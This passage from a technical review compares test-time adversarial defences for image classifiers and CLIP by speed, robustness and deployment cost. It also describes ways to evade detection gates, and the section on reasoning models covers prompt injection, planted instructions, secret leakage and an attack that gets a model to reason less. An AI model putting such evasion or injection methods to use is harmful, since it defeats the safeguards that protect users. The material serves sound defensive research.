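Nie and colleagues report a mean inference time of 15.2 ms for CSR, assuming that half of all images are attacked. If 1% are attacked, the mean is 4.4 ms, or 1.3 times the time without a defence. Of the iterative defences discussed so far, CSR comes closest to undefended speed on ordinary traffic.

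The gates in TTC and MAC protect clean accuracy but don't save time. TTC took 33.2 ms on clean images and 35.1 ms on attacked ones, so the code apparently computes the counterattack for every image and then discards it for images the gate excludes. MAC also computes the whole counterattack before multiplying it by a weight that may be almost zero.

A gate also makes mistakes. Suppose it flags a share $h$ of the attacked images and a share $a$ of the clean ones. With CSR's timings, the mean becomes

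$$4.2 + 22.0\,\big[\,p\,h + (1-p)\,a\,\big] \;\text{ ms},$$

and when attacks are rare, nearly all of the extra time comes from false alarms. (The measured 4.2 ms may already include some. They can amount to at most 3.6% of clean images, because even that many would use up the whole 0.8 ms difference from undefended CLIP.)

*ReACT-CLIP* (Malik, Aremu and colleagues, 2026) reports error rates for a fairly accurate gate. Among images that CLIP classifies correctly, the gate flagged 4.6% of the clean ones and 93.2% of those attacked at 1/255. If one query in a thousand were attacked, the gate would flag about 93 attacked images and 4,600 clean ones in every 100,000 queries. About 98% of corrections would therefore be applied to images that didn't need them. The extra time would still be small, at about 1 ms per query with CSR's correction.

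False alarms can hurt accuracy more, since the correction may make a correct answer wrong. Malik and colleagues improved TTC's gate by using much stronger noise. They found that the pattern TTC relies on reverses as the noise grows. An attacked image's embedding moves slightly less than a clean one's under weak noise, but considerably more under strong noise. They attribute this to the attack putting the embedding in a small, isolated region, which it can leave under strong noise but not under weak noise.

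The "drift gate" adds uniform noise of up to 24/255 and flags the image if its embedding moves by more than 0.85. This takes one extra forward pass, and about 90% of clean images skip the defence. Replacing TTC's gate with the drift gate raised clean accuracy from 61.7% to 73.2%, while accuracy under attack stayed at about 70%. The drift gate does not work on adversarially trained versions of CLIP, where noise affects clean and attacked images similarly.

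### Getting past the gate

An attacked image that the gate misses gets no defence, and results for TTC illustrate how much this matters. Kim and Um measured 4.3% accuracy for TTC on eight datasets with a large version of CLIP, under 100 PGD steps at 4/255. Malik and colleagues measured 69.7% on the same datasets with the same number of steps and budget.

The two groups used versions of CLIP trained on different data, but the defence's settings probably matter more. Kim and Um used TTC's default settings, whereas Malik and colleagues chose the gate's threshold for the best results on these datasets. When Malik and colleagues removed the gate, TTC kept 70.9% under attack. The counterattack therefore works on these images, but a badly set threshold can stop it from running.

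An attacker who knows nothing about MAC can get past its gate by using smaller perturbations. When Malik and colleagues re-tested MAC on nine datasets with 100 PGD steps, its accuracy was 48.6% at 4/255 but only 27.9% at 1/255. Robust accuracy should never rise with the budget, because an attacker allowed 4/255 can also use any perturbation allowed at 1/255. MAC's threshold probably explains the rise, since a weakly attacked image may not move far enough to start the counterattack.

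CSR's gate depends on the attack being in the fine detail. Nie and colleagues tested an attack that recolours the whole image, which blurring does not remove, and CSR's accuracy was 3.7%, compared with 2.2% for undefended CLIP. This shows that an attacker with some freedom to change colours can ignore the defence. It doesn't refute the results at 4/255, because this attack can change pixels by far more than the usual budget allows.

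Within the usual budget, the obvious method is to include the gate in the attack. If $s$ is the gate's suspicion score and $\tau$ its threshold, the attacker solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; L\big(f(x+\delta), y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad s(x+\delta) < \tau .$$

A solution that fools CLIP also fools the defended model, and the attacker never has to differentiate through the correction. Nie and colleagues give a reason to think this is hard for CSR. Confining an attack to low frequencies took a budget of 16/255 to do as much damage as an attack on the finer detail did at 2/255. But the attacker doesn't have to avoid fine detail completely, only to keep the similarity with the blurred copy above 0.85. (An attacker can also open the gate on purpose in order to slow a service down.)

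### Attackers who don't know about the defence

Most of the robustness figures above come from attacks computed without taking the defence into account. Kim and Um and both groups led by Malik state that they computed their standard PGD attacks on CLIP alone. Nie and colleagues report no defence-aware attack on CSR. They also seem to have computed the perturbations on ordinary CLIP even when testing other models, because FARE, an adversarially fine-tuned CLIP, lost only about one point of accuracy on their general object datasets at a budget of 4/255. At the same budget in *ReACT-CLIP*, it lost almost all of its accuracy.

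Kim and Um are the exception. They attacked the whole MAC defence with 100-step PGD, using BPDA with the identity function. MAC's accuracy was 47.4% under AutoAttack but 17.5% under this attack, so almost two thirds of its apparent robustness depended on the attacker not knowing about the defence.

The 17.5% may still overestimate MAC's robustness, because BPDA often does, as it did for NADD. BPDA's approximation was hardly necessary here. MAC takes only four gradient steps, so an attacker could differentiate through the whole procedure, apart from the random alterations, with modest memory.

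AutoAttack also reduced accuracy less than plain PGD did for all four CLIP defences in Kim and Um's comparison. MAC kept 45.2% accuracy under PGD and 47.4% under AutoAttack, while R-TPT kept 37.5% and 43.4%. This is probably because AutoAttack stops once an image is misclassified, which also inflated several of the early defences' results.

CSR's results are another sign that the attack is weak. On the scene datasets, CSR classified 43.8% of images correctly under a 50-step PGD attack at 4/255, but only 39.8% of clean images. An attacker can always leave an image unchanged, so accuracy under a good attack cannot exceed clean accuracy. On the fine-grained datasets, CSR was about ten percentage points more accurate at 4/255 than at 1/255.

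Malik and colleagues call an effect of this kind "label leakage". The attacker uses the correct label to decide which way to push the image, so the push contains information about that label. A defence that reverses the push can move the image towards the correct class, even when CLIP would have misclassified the clean image. To avoid this, they attacked only images that CLIP already classified correctly. The other papers that report higher accuracy under attack than on clean images don't describe such a precaution.

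The justification for testing this way is that anyone can download CLIP and prepare adversarial examples on it, while the people who use CLIP add their defences privately. This accurately describes some attackers. Someone who wants one image to mislead many systems may well prepare it on public encoders and never learn how each system is defended.

Nie and colleagues tested CSR and TTC with LLaVA on 300 photographs, using perturbations of up to 16/255 prepared on CLIP. CSR raised the accuracy of LLaVA's captions from 21.3% to 64.3%, while TTC raised it to only 24.1%. With Qwen2.5-VL, whose image encoder is not CLIP, CSR raised caption accuracy from 18% to 57% against a different attack.

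The assumption that an attacker doesn't know which defence is in use is weaker when the attacker targets one system. MAC, CSR and ReACT-CLIP all have public code, and their papers give the default settings, so the attacker only has to guess among a few known defences, perhaps after sending some test images. MAC's results show how much a correct guess helps the attacker. A wrong guess may help little, since images prepared against MAC left R-TPT at 36.2%, barely below the 37.5% under ordinary PGD. An operator could therefore gain some protection by keeping the choice of defence secret or changing it often, but the published robustness figures would then reflect the secrecy as much as the defence.

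Malik and colleagues add that the assumption suits their drift gate because the gate only detects attacks, and the defences behind it still process the original image. This doesn't help much, because the gate's score is a simple function of CLIP's embeddings, and an attacker who knows about the gate can include the score in their objective.

### Defences with less optimisation

Strong noise works about as well as TTC against attackers who don't know the defence. When Malik and colleagues added uniform noise of up to 48/255 to every image, CLIP's accuracy under attack rose from almost zero to 60.5%. This defence needs only a single forward pass and no gradients. With the drift gate placed in front of the noise, the average of clean and attacked accuracy was 66.6%, slightly above the 65.7% for TTC with its original gate.

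With the drift gate, TTC's mean rose to 71.4%, but AOM reached 72.8% with the same gate, using only forward passes. AOM averages the embeddings of ten noisy copies of the image, then moves the original embedding to that average and a little beyond. In these tests, gradient steps on the image gave no advantage over averaging noisy copies.

ReACT-CLIP is an extension of AOM that adjusts the noise to each image. It measures how far the embedding moves under weak noise ($d_{\text{low}}$) and under stronger noise ($d_{\text{high}}$), and computes the relative increase

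$$r = \frac{d_{\text{high}} - d_{\text{low}}}{d_{\text{low}}}, \qquad \sigma = 0.03 + 0.042\,r .$$

More strongly attacked images tend to have a larger $r$ and get a larger noise level $\sigma$. The gate adds $r$ to a measure of how much CLIP's prediction changes when the image is slightly altered, and flags the image if the sum reaches 0.7. For a flagged image, ReACT-CLIP averages the embeddings of ten noisy copies with noise level $\sigma$, then moves the original embedding toward that average by twice the distance between them.

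ReACT-CLIP takes four forward passes for a clean image and 14 for a flagged one. The four gate passes can run in parallel, and so can the ten that follow, so a flagged image needs only two passes in sequence, compared with about eight in CSR. ReACT-CLIP should therefore have low latency on any GPU with spare capacity, and it needs no memory for gradients.

Across 12 datasets, Malik and colleagues measured 65.4% accuracy on clean images with their defence, against 66.5% for undefended CLIP. Under an attack of ten PGD steps computed on CLIP alone, the defended model's accuracy was between 58% and 61% at every budget from 1/255 to 16/255. With a fixed noise level and a simpler gate, accuracy fell to 10.6% at 16/255.

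The nearly constant accuracy is a strength only against attackers who ignore the defence. With a larger perturbation budget, PGD moves the embedding further, which makes the attack easier to detect. The gate flagged 93.2% of attacked images at 1/255 and all of them at 16/255. An attacker who knew about the defence would use the extra budget to keep $r$ small, so that the gate stayed closed or the noise level was too low. This attack would be easy to run, because the defence takes at most 14 forward passes and is differentiable except for the gate's yes-or-no decision.

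*Backdoor as Probe* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the gradient steps but reduces the gate's computation to almost nothing. The defender plants a backdoor, normally a form of attack, which alters the model so that a hidden trigger produces a chosen response. Adversarial perturbations serve as the trigger.

The defender first records how PGD changes the activations at one layer of CLIP, averaged over 1,000 images. From this average the method builds a trigger direction $t$, using only directions in which clean images have little activity. It also selects a response direction $y$ that clean images rarely produce. A small change to the layer's weights $W$ then connects the two:

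$$W' = W + \frac{y\,t^{\top}}{\|t\|_2^2} .$$

An input along $t$ now produces an extra output along $y$. The gate measures the strength of that output during the ordinary forward pass, so it needs no second pass. If the gate flags an image, the defence applies two steps of TTC's counterattack and one step towards typical clean activations.

The table compares this method with the others on 16 datasets, under a ten-step PGD attack at 1/255. Wang and colleagues don't include CSR, but their figures for TTC and R-TPT match those in the CSR paper, so the results should be comparable.

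| Method | Time, clean image | Time, attacked image | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 3.4 ms | 3.4 ms | 63.6% | 1.0% |
| TTC | 33.2 ms | 35.1 ms | 55.0% | 24.5% |
| R-TPT | 176 ms | 176 ms | 63.3% | 51.2% |
| CSR | 4.2 ms | 26.2 ms | 62.9% | 58.1% |
| Backdoor as Probe | 3.8 ms | 57.4 ms | 61.1% | 52.3% |

Backdoor as Probe takes more than twice as long as CSR on an attacked image, although both use three gradient steps. Its mean time per image is about $3.8 + 53.6\,p$ ms, where $p$ is the fraction of images attacked. This is lower than CSR's mean time only if fewer than about 1.3% of images are attacked, and then by at most 0.4 ms. CSR is also more accurate on both clean and attacked images. On LLaVA, Backdoor as Probe raised a caption score from 21.1 to 24.6 on 100 attacked photographs, too small a gain to mean much with so few images.

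Wang and colleagues tested an attack that targets the gate, whereas the CSR paper reports no such test. The attack maximises the classification loss minus a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, that applies whenever the gate's reading exceeds the threshold. On ImageNet at 1/255, the defence's accuracy was 39.6% with $\beta=0$, 27.2% with $\beta=0.1$ and 34.7% with $\beta=1$. As with REAL, an attacker could do better by trying several weights on each image. The attack also used only ten steps and did not account for the three correction steps, so 27.2% probably overestimates the defence's robust accuracy.

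## Would the same computation buy more robustness elsewhere?

Adversarial training takes extra computation once, while a test-time defence takes it on every query. If robust training needs $C$ more GPU time than ordinary training and the defence adds $c$ to each query, the defence has used as much as the training after

$$N = \frac{C}{c}$$

queries. DiffPure adds about 10.5 seconds per image on a V100. Against 1,000 GPU-hours of robust training on the same hardware, that gives

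$$N = \frac{1000 \times 3600}{10.5} \approx 343{,}000 \text{ images}.$$

A service that classifies a million images a day would pass this point in about eight hours.

### How far the break-even point moves

Faster defences take much longer to reach it. Each row of the table assumes 1,000 hours of training on the GPU used for its timing.

| Defence | Extra time per image | Break-even |
|---|---|---|
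| DiffPure, V100 | 10.5 s | 343,000 images |
| DiffPure, H100 | 4.1 s | about 870,000 |
| NADD, ImageNet | 1.08 s | 3.3 million |
| OSCP | 0.1 s | 36 million |
| CSR, attacked image | 22.8 ms | 158 million |
| CRDR compression | 15 ms | 240 million |
| CSR, clean image | 0.8 ms | 4.5 billion |

Training the best CIFAR-10 models takes on the order of a thousand GPU-hours. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) used more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations to train theirs in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They equate $10^{30}$ operations with about 3,000 years of work for 25,000 recent data-centre GPUs, and at that pace $10^{21}$ operations take about 660 GPU-hours. Real training runs are slower, so theirs probably took between 900 and 2,200.

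The 343,000 also depends on purifying one image at a time, which leaves the GPU almost idle when the images are as small as CIFAR-10's. The break-even point is much higher if we count arithmetic instead of seconds. Bartoldson and colleagues attack each training image with ten PGD steps, and they estimate that this makes a training iteration take nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. An ordinary iteration takes about as much arithmetic as three forward passes, so theirs takes about 27. Their best model trained on 300 million different synthetic images, which comes to 8.1 billion forward passes if it saw each image once. If a pass through the diffusion network took as much arithmetic as a pass through this classifier, a 100-step purifier would reach that total after 81 million images. An operator who can fill the GPU with large batches could therefore run DiffPure on far more than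 343,000 small images before using as much GPU time as the training did.

But many robust models are free to download, which makes $C$ zero for anyone whose task they fit. $N$ also compares only the computation the two options need, and on CIFAR-10 they differ in robustness. DiffPure keeps between 43% and 47% accuracy under exact gradients, while the best static models keep more than 70%.

### What adversarial training now achieves

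*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 adversarially trained models from *RobustBench*, the newest from 2024, with conventionally trained ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 model is a 94-layer WideResNet with a modification called MeanSparse. It classifies 93.6% of clean images correctly and 75.3% under AutoAttack. Bartoldson and colleagues' model has the same basic architecture and reaches 73.7% under attack.

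On ImageNet, AdvXL made the most progress by scaling up both the model and the training data. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a model with about a billion parameters, trained on about 5 billion examples.

Adversarial training can also give some robustness with much less computation if the attack inside the training loop takes one gradient step instead of ten. The simplest version fails completely at a perturbation budget of 8/255 because the network learns to resist only that single-step attack. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports 42.4% accuracy under AutoAttack for a WideResNet-28-10 trained with a better-designed single step.

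| Model | Data and budget | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16 with MeanSparse | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| WideResNet-94-16, Bartoldson and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| 79-million-parameter model, Bartoldson and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | – | 71.6% |
| WideResNet-28-10, one-step training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 79.8% | 42.4% |
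| AdvXL | ImageNet, 4/255 | 83.9% | 71% |

One-step training therefore gets close to DiffPure's corrected accuracy with very little extra computation. The single attack step adds the equivalent of about two forward passes per training image, or about 10 million over 100 epochs on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. A 100-step purifier with a network of the same size would use that many on 100,000 queries. DiffPure is about nine points more accurate on clean images, though, so an operator who expects few attacks might still prefer it.

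The best robust static models also need more computation at inference, because they are large. Parameter counts that Bartoldson and colleagues give for similar networks suggest that the 94-layer model has about 365 million parameters, ten times as many as the WideResNet-28-10 used in most purification tests. If computation grows in proportion, each query takes about ten times as much. DiffPure, by comparison, multiplied the smaller classifier's running time by 190.

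Some of the computation is avoidable. Bartoldson and colleagues varied model size and the number and quality of training images produced by generative models, then fitted formulas that predict robustness from all three. They found that earlier work had used computation inefficiently. By balancing the three factors better, they surpassed the previous best result with 20% fewer operations in training and 70% fewer at inference.

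Their formulas also predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 levels off near 90% however much computation goes into training, and that reaching human performance would take the $10^{30}$ operations mentioned above, a billion times what their best model needed. Part of the remaining error comes from the attacked images themselves. In a small study, people also scored only about 90% on them, because roughly one perturbation in ten had changed the picture enough that its original label no longer fitted.

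### What adversarial training gives up

The defender has to choose in advance which attacks to train against. Zaremba and colleagues consider this a more fundamental problem than the computation, since nobody can list every change an attacker might make to an input without altering its correct answer. For example, static models trained only on attacks with a per-pixel limit did far worse than DiffPure when Li and colleagues limited the total change across the image instead. The defender also has to train again for each new kind of attack and each new version of the underlying model. $C$ is then spent again in each training run, and $N$ is the number of queries between one run and the next.

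Bunzel measured the loss of accuracy on clean images by matching nearly all of the 186 models with a conventionally trained network of the same or a similar architecture. The average loss was 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, which has as many images as CIFAR-10 but ten times as many classes, the average loss was 17.5 points under the same kind of attack, although most of those matches were approximate. These averages include many old models. The top CIFAR-10 entry is only about 2 points less accurate than ordinary WideResNets, which reach 95% to 96%.

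The loss is most serious for CLIP. Nie and colleagues, who developed CSR, tested two versions, TeCoA and FARE, that other researchers had fine-tuned on adversarial examples made from ImageNet. Average accuracy on clean images was 63.6% for the original CLIP, 43.6% for TeCoA and 50.1% for FARE. The fine-tuning seems to preserve most of CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet but reduce it on many other datasets. TeCoA lost only 7.6 points on ImageNet, but its accuracy on photographs of food fell from 84.8% to 30.6%. FARE became slightly better at recognising cars, but its accuracy on satellite images fell from 42.9% to 12.6%.

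Mistakes on clean images belong in the break-even calculation too. Suppose the adversarially trained model gets an extra fraction $a$ of clean images wrong, compared with the test-time defence, and each mistake costs the operator $v$. Then

$$N = \frac{C}{c - a\,v},$$

and if $a\,v$ is larger than $c$, training never pays off. For FARE against CSR, $a$ is 0.128. CSR's extra 0.8 milliseconds on a clean image costs about 0.00004 cents at two dollars per GPU-hour, so a mistake only has to cost more than 0.00035 cents for CSR to come out ahead. The computation hardly matters in this comparison. What matters is whether CSR's robustness would survive a defence-aware attack.

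The same formula favours training for the largest CIFAR-10 models, because these models are also more accurate than DiffPure on clean images, which makes $a$ negative.

More thorough adversarial training may make CLIP much more robust than light fine-tuning does. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) lists results for three versions of the vision-language model LLaVA on four captioning and question-answering tests under attack. The ordinary version averaged 1.0, a version with FARE's image encoder averaged 20.1, and a version called Delta2 averaged 61.5. Delta2's developers trained the CLIP encoder adversarially from the start on web-scale data, then kept using adversarial examples while teaching the model to follow instructions. This takes far more training compute, which only makes sense for a model that many people will use.

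### Changes that add almost no computation

An operator could also modify a robust static model slightly and keep its speed. Singh and colleagues do this with robust feature inference, which edits the last layer. In most classifiers this layer computes the score of class $c$ as $\beta_c^{\top}\phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is the list of features from the layer before and $\beta_c$ holds the weights for that class. The method works out the main directions $u_i$ in which the features vary over the training images, and the amount of variation $\lambda_i$ along each. It then gives every direction a value for each class,

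$$s_c(u_i) = \lambda_i\,(\beta_c^{\top}u_i)^2,$$

and keeps only the highest-scoring few. Directions with little variation contribute little to correct answers but still give an attacker something to push on. Removing them is a single edit to $\beta$, made before deployment, so inference takes exactly as much computation as before.

Because the edited model is still an ordinary static network, AutoAttack is a fair test of it. On a WideResNet-28-10, the edit raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 59.5% to 60.7%, or to 61.0% with the best number of directions. These gains are probably overstated. Singh and colleagues measured accuracies of 60.2% and 60.4%, respectively, under FAB alone. FAB is one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, and accuracy under the full set can't be higher than under one of its attacks with the same settings. The improvement is then at most 0.7 to 0.9 points. The edit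 may still be worthwhile, since it adds no computation at inference and lowers accuracy on clean images by only 0.1 points.

Kulkarni and Weng (2024), in *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense*, use a second forward pass. They noticed that successful attacks weaken the neurons that matter for the correct class and strengthen those that matter for the wrong one. Before deployment, they rank the neurons of a late layer by their importance to each class. The defence then handles a query as follows:

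1. Add a little random noise to the image and run the classifier to get a provisional label.
2. Run the classifier again on the original image, keeping only the 50 neurons most important to that label and switching off the rest of the layer.
3. Return the answer from the second pass.

Without the noise, masking has the same flaw as the anti-adversary defence. A wrong provisional label selects the wrong neurons, and the second pass then gives the same wrong label. Kulkarni and Weng recognised this problem and tested for it. With masking but no noise, one classifier's accuracy rose from 56.2% to 59.0% under AutoAttack but stayed at 56.1% under their full set of attacks. Adding the noise raised the latter figure to 57.5%.

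Their full set of nine attacks, six of them prepared on the undefended model, is among the better evaluations in this literature. It counts an image as lost if any attack succeeds. Average gains under it were between 1.1 and 1.7 points on CIFAR-10 and between 0.6 and 0.9 on ImageNet. The set omits one obvious attack, which is to perturb the image so that the undefended classifier gets it wrong under most draws of the noise. The provisional label would then be wrong, and the masking would not help. An attack on the complete defence could find such images in principle, but the defence turns the provisional label into an almost all-or-nothing choice, which may leave little gradient to follow.

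Using the extra time to run a larger network seems to improve robustness more. Kulkarni and Weng applied their defence to two networks that had received the same kind of adversarial training. On the smaller one, a ResNet-18, the second pass doubled inference time and raised accuracy under the nine attacks from 52.5% to 53.4%. The larger one, a WideResNet-34-10, reached 57.7% without the defence, about 5 points above the undefended ResNet-18, and was also 3 points more accurate on clean images. In Singh and colleagues' timings, it takes about 3.1 times as long per image as a similar 18-layer network. The larger network does have to be trained first, which the defence avoids.

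*DRIFT* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2025) reports much larger gains for almost no computation. The defence puts one of four small filters, chosen at random for each query, in front of an ordinary ImageNet classifier. Each filter has fewer than a thousand parameters and changes the image slightly. During training, a penalty makes the gradients through different filters point in different directions, so that a perturbation computed through one filter should fail against the others. The paper lists 0.4 milliseconds and 0.03 GB of memory per image. The memory figure must leave out the classifier, since a ResNet-50's weights alone take about 0.1 GB.

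In their main test, a vision transformer with DRIFT kept 56.7% accuracy at 4/255, with the attacker averaging gradients over five random runs per step. More runs weakened the defence considerably:

| Budget | 5 runs | 10 runs | 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 82.0% | 77.2% | 76.1% |
| 2/255 | 74.6% | 64.5% | 60.8% |
| 4/255 | 57.6% | 44.4% | 38.6% |
| 8/255 | 37.5% | 24.8% | 18.5% |

An attacker doesn't need random runs, because there are only four filters. Computing the gradient through each filter once gives the exact average gradient and takes less computation than the five-run attack. Five random draws include only about three of the four filters on average, which helps explain why the main test was so weak. The exact attack should be at least as strong as the one with 20 runs, so 38.6% is a generous estimate.

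The comparison with adversarial training is also uneven. Guesmi and Shafique's adversarially trained ResNet kept 3.1% accuracy under AutoAttack, while the ImageNet models in Bunzel's comparison average 46.7% at the same budget. Most of the percentages in DRIFT's main comparison are multiples of 1/189, so the tests may have used only 189 images, which would give a standard error of more than three points.

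### Language models that reason for longer

An operator can also use more computation at inference by letting a reasoning language model write more intermediate steps before it answers. This involves no gradient steps and no separate defence. Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether longer reasoning makes two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, harder to attack.

Zaremba and colleagues varied both the attacker's effort and the amount of reasoning the model did. In many of their tests, the attacker controlled part of the model's input. The model might have to solve an arithmetic problem while ignoring a marked passage meant to change the answer, or answer a question from a web page that contained planted instructions. On tasks with a clear right answer, the attack's success rate often fell towards zero as reasoning increased. In some cases it rose at first, probably because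 a model needs a minimum of computation to follow the attacker's instructions. The researchers had not trained the models against these attacks.

Longer reasoning also improves ordinary performance, whereas most defences in image classification reduce it. If an operator already pays for the computation for other reasons, the added robustness costs nothing extra.

One important exception was harmful requests, which more reasoning did not reliably stop because the rules about what a model may answer are often ambiguous, and attackers found phrasings that did not clearly break them. More reasoning also did little against manipulated images. According to McDonald and colleagues, the success rate of one set of adversarial images fell only from 46% to 39% at the highest level of reasoning tested. Zaremba and colleagues also describe an attack that removes the protection by getting the model to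 reason less.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025; not the Wu group behind the hedge defence) repeated the experiment on 12 open models in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* They controlled the length of the reasoning by cutting it off at a limit or prompting the model to continue. When the limit rose from 100 to 16,000 tokens (short pieces of text), one model's resistance to planted instructions rose from about 35% to 75%, and its success at keeping a secret contained in its instructions rose from about 60% to 80%. As in OpenAI's experiment, longer reasoning did not clearly improve resistance to harmful requests. The prompts explicitly told the models to ignore other instructions, and longer reasoning mainly helped them notice and apply that rule.

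The result reversed when Wu and colleagues judged the reasoning itself instead of the final answer. For another model, the share of cases without unwanted content in the reasoning fell from about 90% to below 20% over the same range. They explain this with a simple bound. If every token carries a risk of at least $p$ of revealing something harmful, then the chance that it happens somewhere in $L$ tokens is at least

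$$1-(1-p)^L .$$

With a risk of one in 10,000 per token, that is 1% after 100 tokens and 80% after 16,000.

How much this matters depends on what the attacker wants. A secret that appears in visible reasoning has leaked, even if the final answer omits it. A planted instruction that the model considers and then rejects does no harm, unless the model uses a tool to follow it before rejecting it. Wu and colleagues demonstrated that risk in a small experiment. They also warn that hiding the reasoning is only a partial solution, because attackers can sometimes get a model to reveal it.

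McDonald and colleagues suggest that the failure on images occurs because adversarial perturbations can destroy the model's understanding of the picture. The model needs that understanding to apply a rule such as "ignore the text in this picture", and more reasoning about a misperceived image won't restore it. They therefore expect extra computation at inference to help most when training has already made the model fairly robust.

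McDonald and colleagues tested this on the three versions of LLaVA. The attacker perturbed an image by up to 16/255 to make the model produce a chosen sentence. The researchers recorded the attacker's loss, which is higher when the model is less likely to produce that sentence. They then added an instruction to disregard any text in the image.

| Model | Loss without the instruction | Loss with the instruction |
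|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, not robust | 2.0 | attack succeeded |
| LLaVA with FARE's encoder | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| Delta2 | 12.4 | 21.1 |

The instruction helped only the most robust model. The test was narrow, with two runs per setting, and a longer or better attack might succeed even if the loss is still high after 300 attack steps. A second experiment used images that others had prepared to attack a different system. On these images, longer reasoning initially helped InternVL 3.5, a reasoning model that accepts images, very little. It improved accuracy significantly after McDonald and colleagues fine-tuned the model's image encoder on adversarial examples.

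Diffusion purifiers showed the opposite pattern in Lee and Kim's tests, where an adversarially trained classifier became less robust with a purifier in front of it. A purifier alters the image that the classifier has learned to handle, while reasoning leaves the image unchanged and uses whatever the encoder has preserved. For a model that reasons about images, it would therefore be sensible to make the encoder robust first and then spend compute on longer reasoning.

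## Can these defences be deployed?

Croce and colleagues questioned the applicability of iterative test-time defences that make inference hundreds of times slower than normal. Some services could still use a defence that takes ten seconds per image, depending on how many images arrive, how long each one can wait and how serious a wrong answer would be.

### A million images a day

A service that processes $N$ images a day, one at a time and at $t$ seconds each, keeps

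$$G = \frac{N\,t}{86{,}400}$$

At 10.56 seconds per image, DiffPure would need about 122 GPUs running continuously to process a million images a day. A purifier that takes 0.2 seconds per image would need between two and three, and the undefended classifier, at 0.055 seconds, would need less than one. At two dollars per GPU-hour, DiffPure would cost about $5,900 a day and the undefended classifier about $31.

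These figures assume that images arrive at a constant rate and that no GPU breaks down or sits idle. Real traffic is uneven, and a system with no spare capacity builds a queue whenever images arrive faster than average. If traffic in the busiest hour is three times the average, DiffPure needs about 370 GPUs to keep up.

If a GPU could purify 64 small images in the time it takes for one, batching could reduce the number of GPUs from 122 to two, but labels would take longer to arrive. A million images a day is 11.6 per second, so the first image in a batch of 64 would wait 5.5 seconds for the batch to fill and 16 seconds in total for its label. Batching would help less with larger images, because each one already uses more of the GPU's capacity.

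A million images a day is also modest for a large platform. Microsoft Research's *Watch For*, which analyses images and video for several Microsoft products, processes more than 4 billion frames a month. The table applies the formula to both volumes, using unbatched times or the nearest published figure. The times come from different GPUs and image sizes, so the GPU counts are rough.

| Defence | Seconds per image | GPUs for a million images a day | GPUs for 4 billion frames a month |
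|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.055 | 0.6 | 85 |
| OSCP | 0.1 | 1.2 | 154 |
| DBLP | 0.2 | 2.3 | 309 |
| NADD, ImageNet | 1.08 | 12.5 | 1,670 |
| DiffPure, CIFAR-10 | 10.56 | 122 | 16,300 |

### How long an image can wait

Driving has one of the tightest time limits. In *The Architectural Implications of Autonomous Driving* (2018), Lin, Zhang and colleagues argue that a self-driving car should react faster than a person, whose fastest actions take 100 to 150 milliseconds. They therefore allow the car 100 milliseconds to process the traffic situation and want it to do so at least ten times a second. They based the limit on human reaction times and specifications published by companies, not on a legal requirement, since regulators had only begun to write rules for such cars.

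A defence would get only part of the 100 milliseconds. The field study *Towards Safety-Aware Computing System Design in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) found that perception took 74% of the computer's response time. At that share, the car has 74 milliseconds for all of its perception, including any defence. The car may also have several cameras. Two of the driving models in the industry benchmark described in *MLPerf Automotive* (Shojaei, Djurdjevic and colleagues, 2025) take six images at once. At ten frames a second, the defence would have to purify 60 images every second, which would take six GPUs at OSCP's speed.

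A car moving at speed $v$ travels $vL$ metres during a delay of $L$ seconds. At 50 km/h, that is 2.8 metres for a delay of 0.2 seconds and 147 metres for DiffPure's delay of 10.56 seconds. In *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network*, Weng and Yun (2026) added delays to a driving network in a simulator. With up to 100 milliseconds of delay, the car finished at least 11 of 12 runs in every configuration. With 200 milliseconds, it finished at most one and collided in at least ten. The longer delays also made the controller issue commands less often, so the age of the images may not fully explain the failures.

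*COLA* (2023) identifies tail latency, the time taken by the slowest small fraction of responses, as the key factor in the safety of autonomous vehicles. Its analysis counts the time a new frame waits while the computer finishes an earlier one as part of the car's reaction time. A defence that takes longer than the interval between frames would make nearly every frame wait, unless the car skipped some.

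Livestream moderation allows more time. *Dynamic Content Moderation in Livestreams* (Yew, Xu et al., 2025) describes a system in use at TikTok that cuts each stream into 20-second clips and checks them separately. Viewers may have watched 20 seconds before the check begins, so another second or two should do little harm. FMVP, which purifies a short video in 1.44 to 2.88 seconds, might be fast enough.

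Computation is a bigger obstacle there. A large multimodal model did best in TikTok's offline tests, but Yew and colleagues considered it too computationally demanding to run on every stream and trained smaller models to imitate it. A purifier that multiplied the computation those smaller models need would have the same problem. The platform also has more ordinary errors to fix. Its classifier catches 67% of violations at a setting where 80% of its alerts are correct, so many prohibited streams get past it without any adversarial perturbation.

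Defences that take seconds per image are easiest to accept when nobody is waiting for the result. For example, DiffPure takes 11.13 seconds to process a 256-by-256-pixel image, so a hospital with one GPU could re-check 1,000 stored scans of that size overnight, in about three hours. Larger scans would take longer. The hospital would also need a diffusion model trained on scans, because one trained on photographs might remove small details that a diagnosis depends on.

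### LightPure on a small computer

Khalili, Bright and colleagues (2024), in *LightPure*, designed a purifier for cars, drones and robots. They ran it on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia computer with 8 GB of memory. LightPure replaces the long denoising process with a single pass through a GAN generator, which they train as follows:

1. Add a little noise to a clean image $x_0$ to get $x_1$, then add more noise to get $x_2$.
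2. Let the generator estimate the clean image from $x_2$ in one pass.
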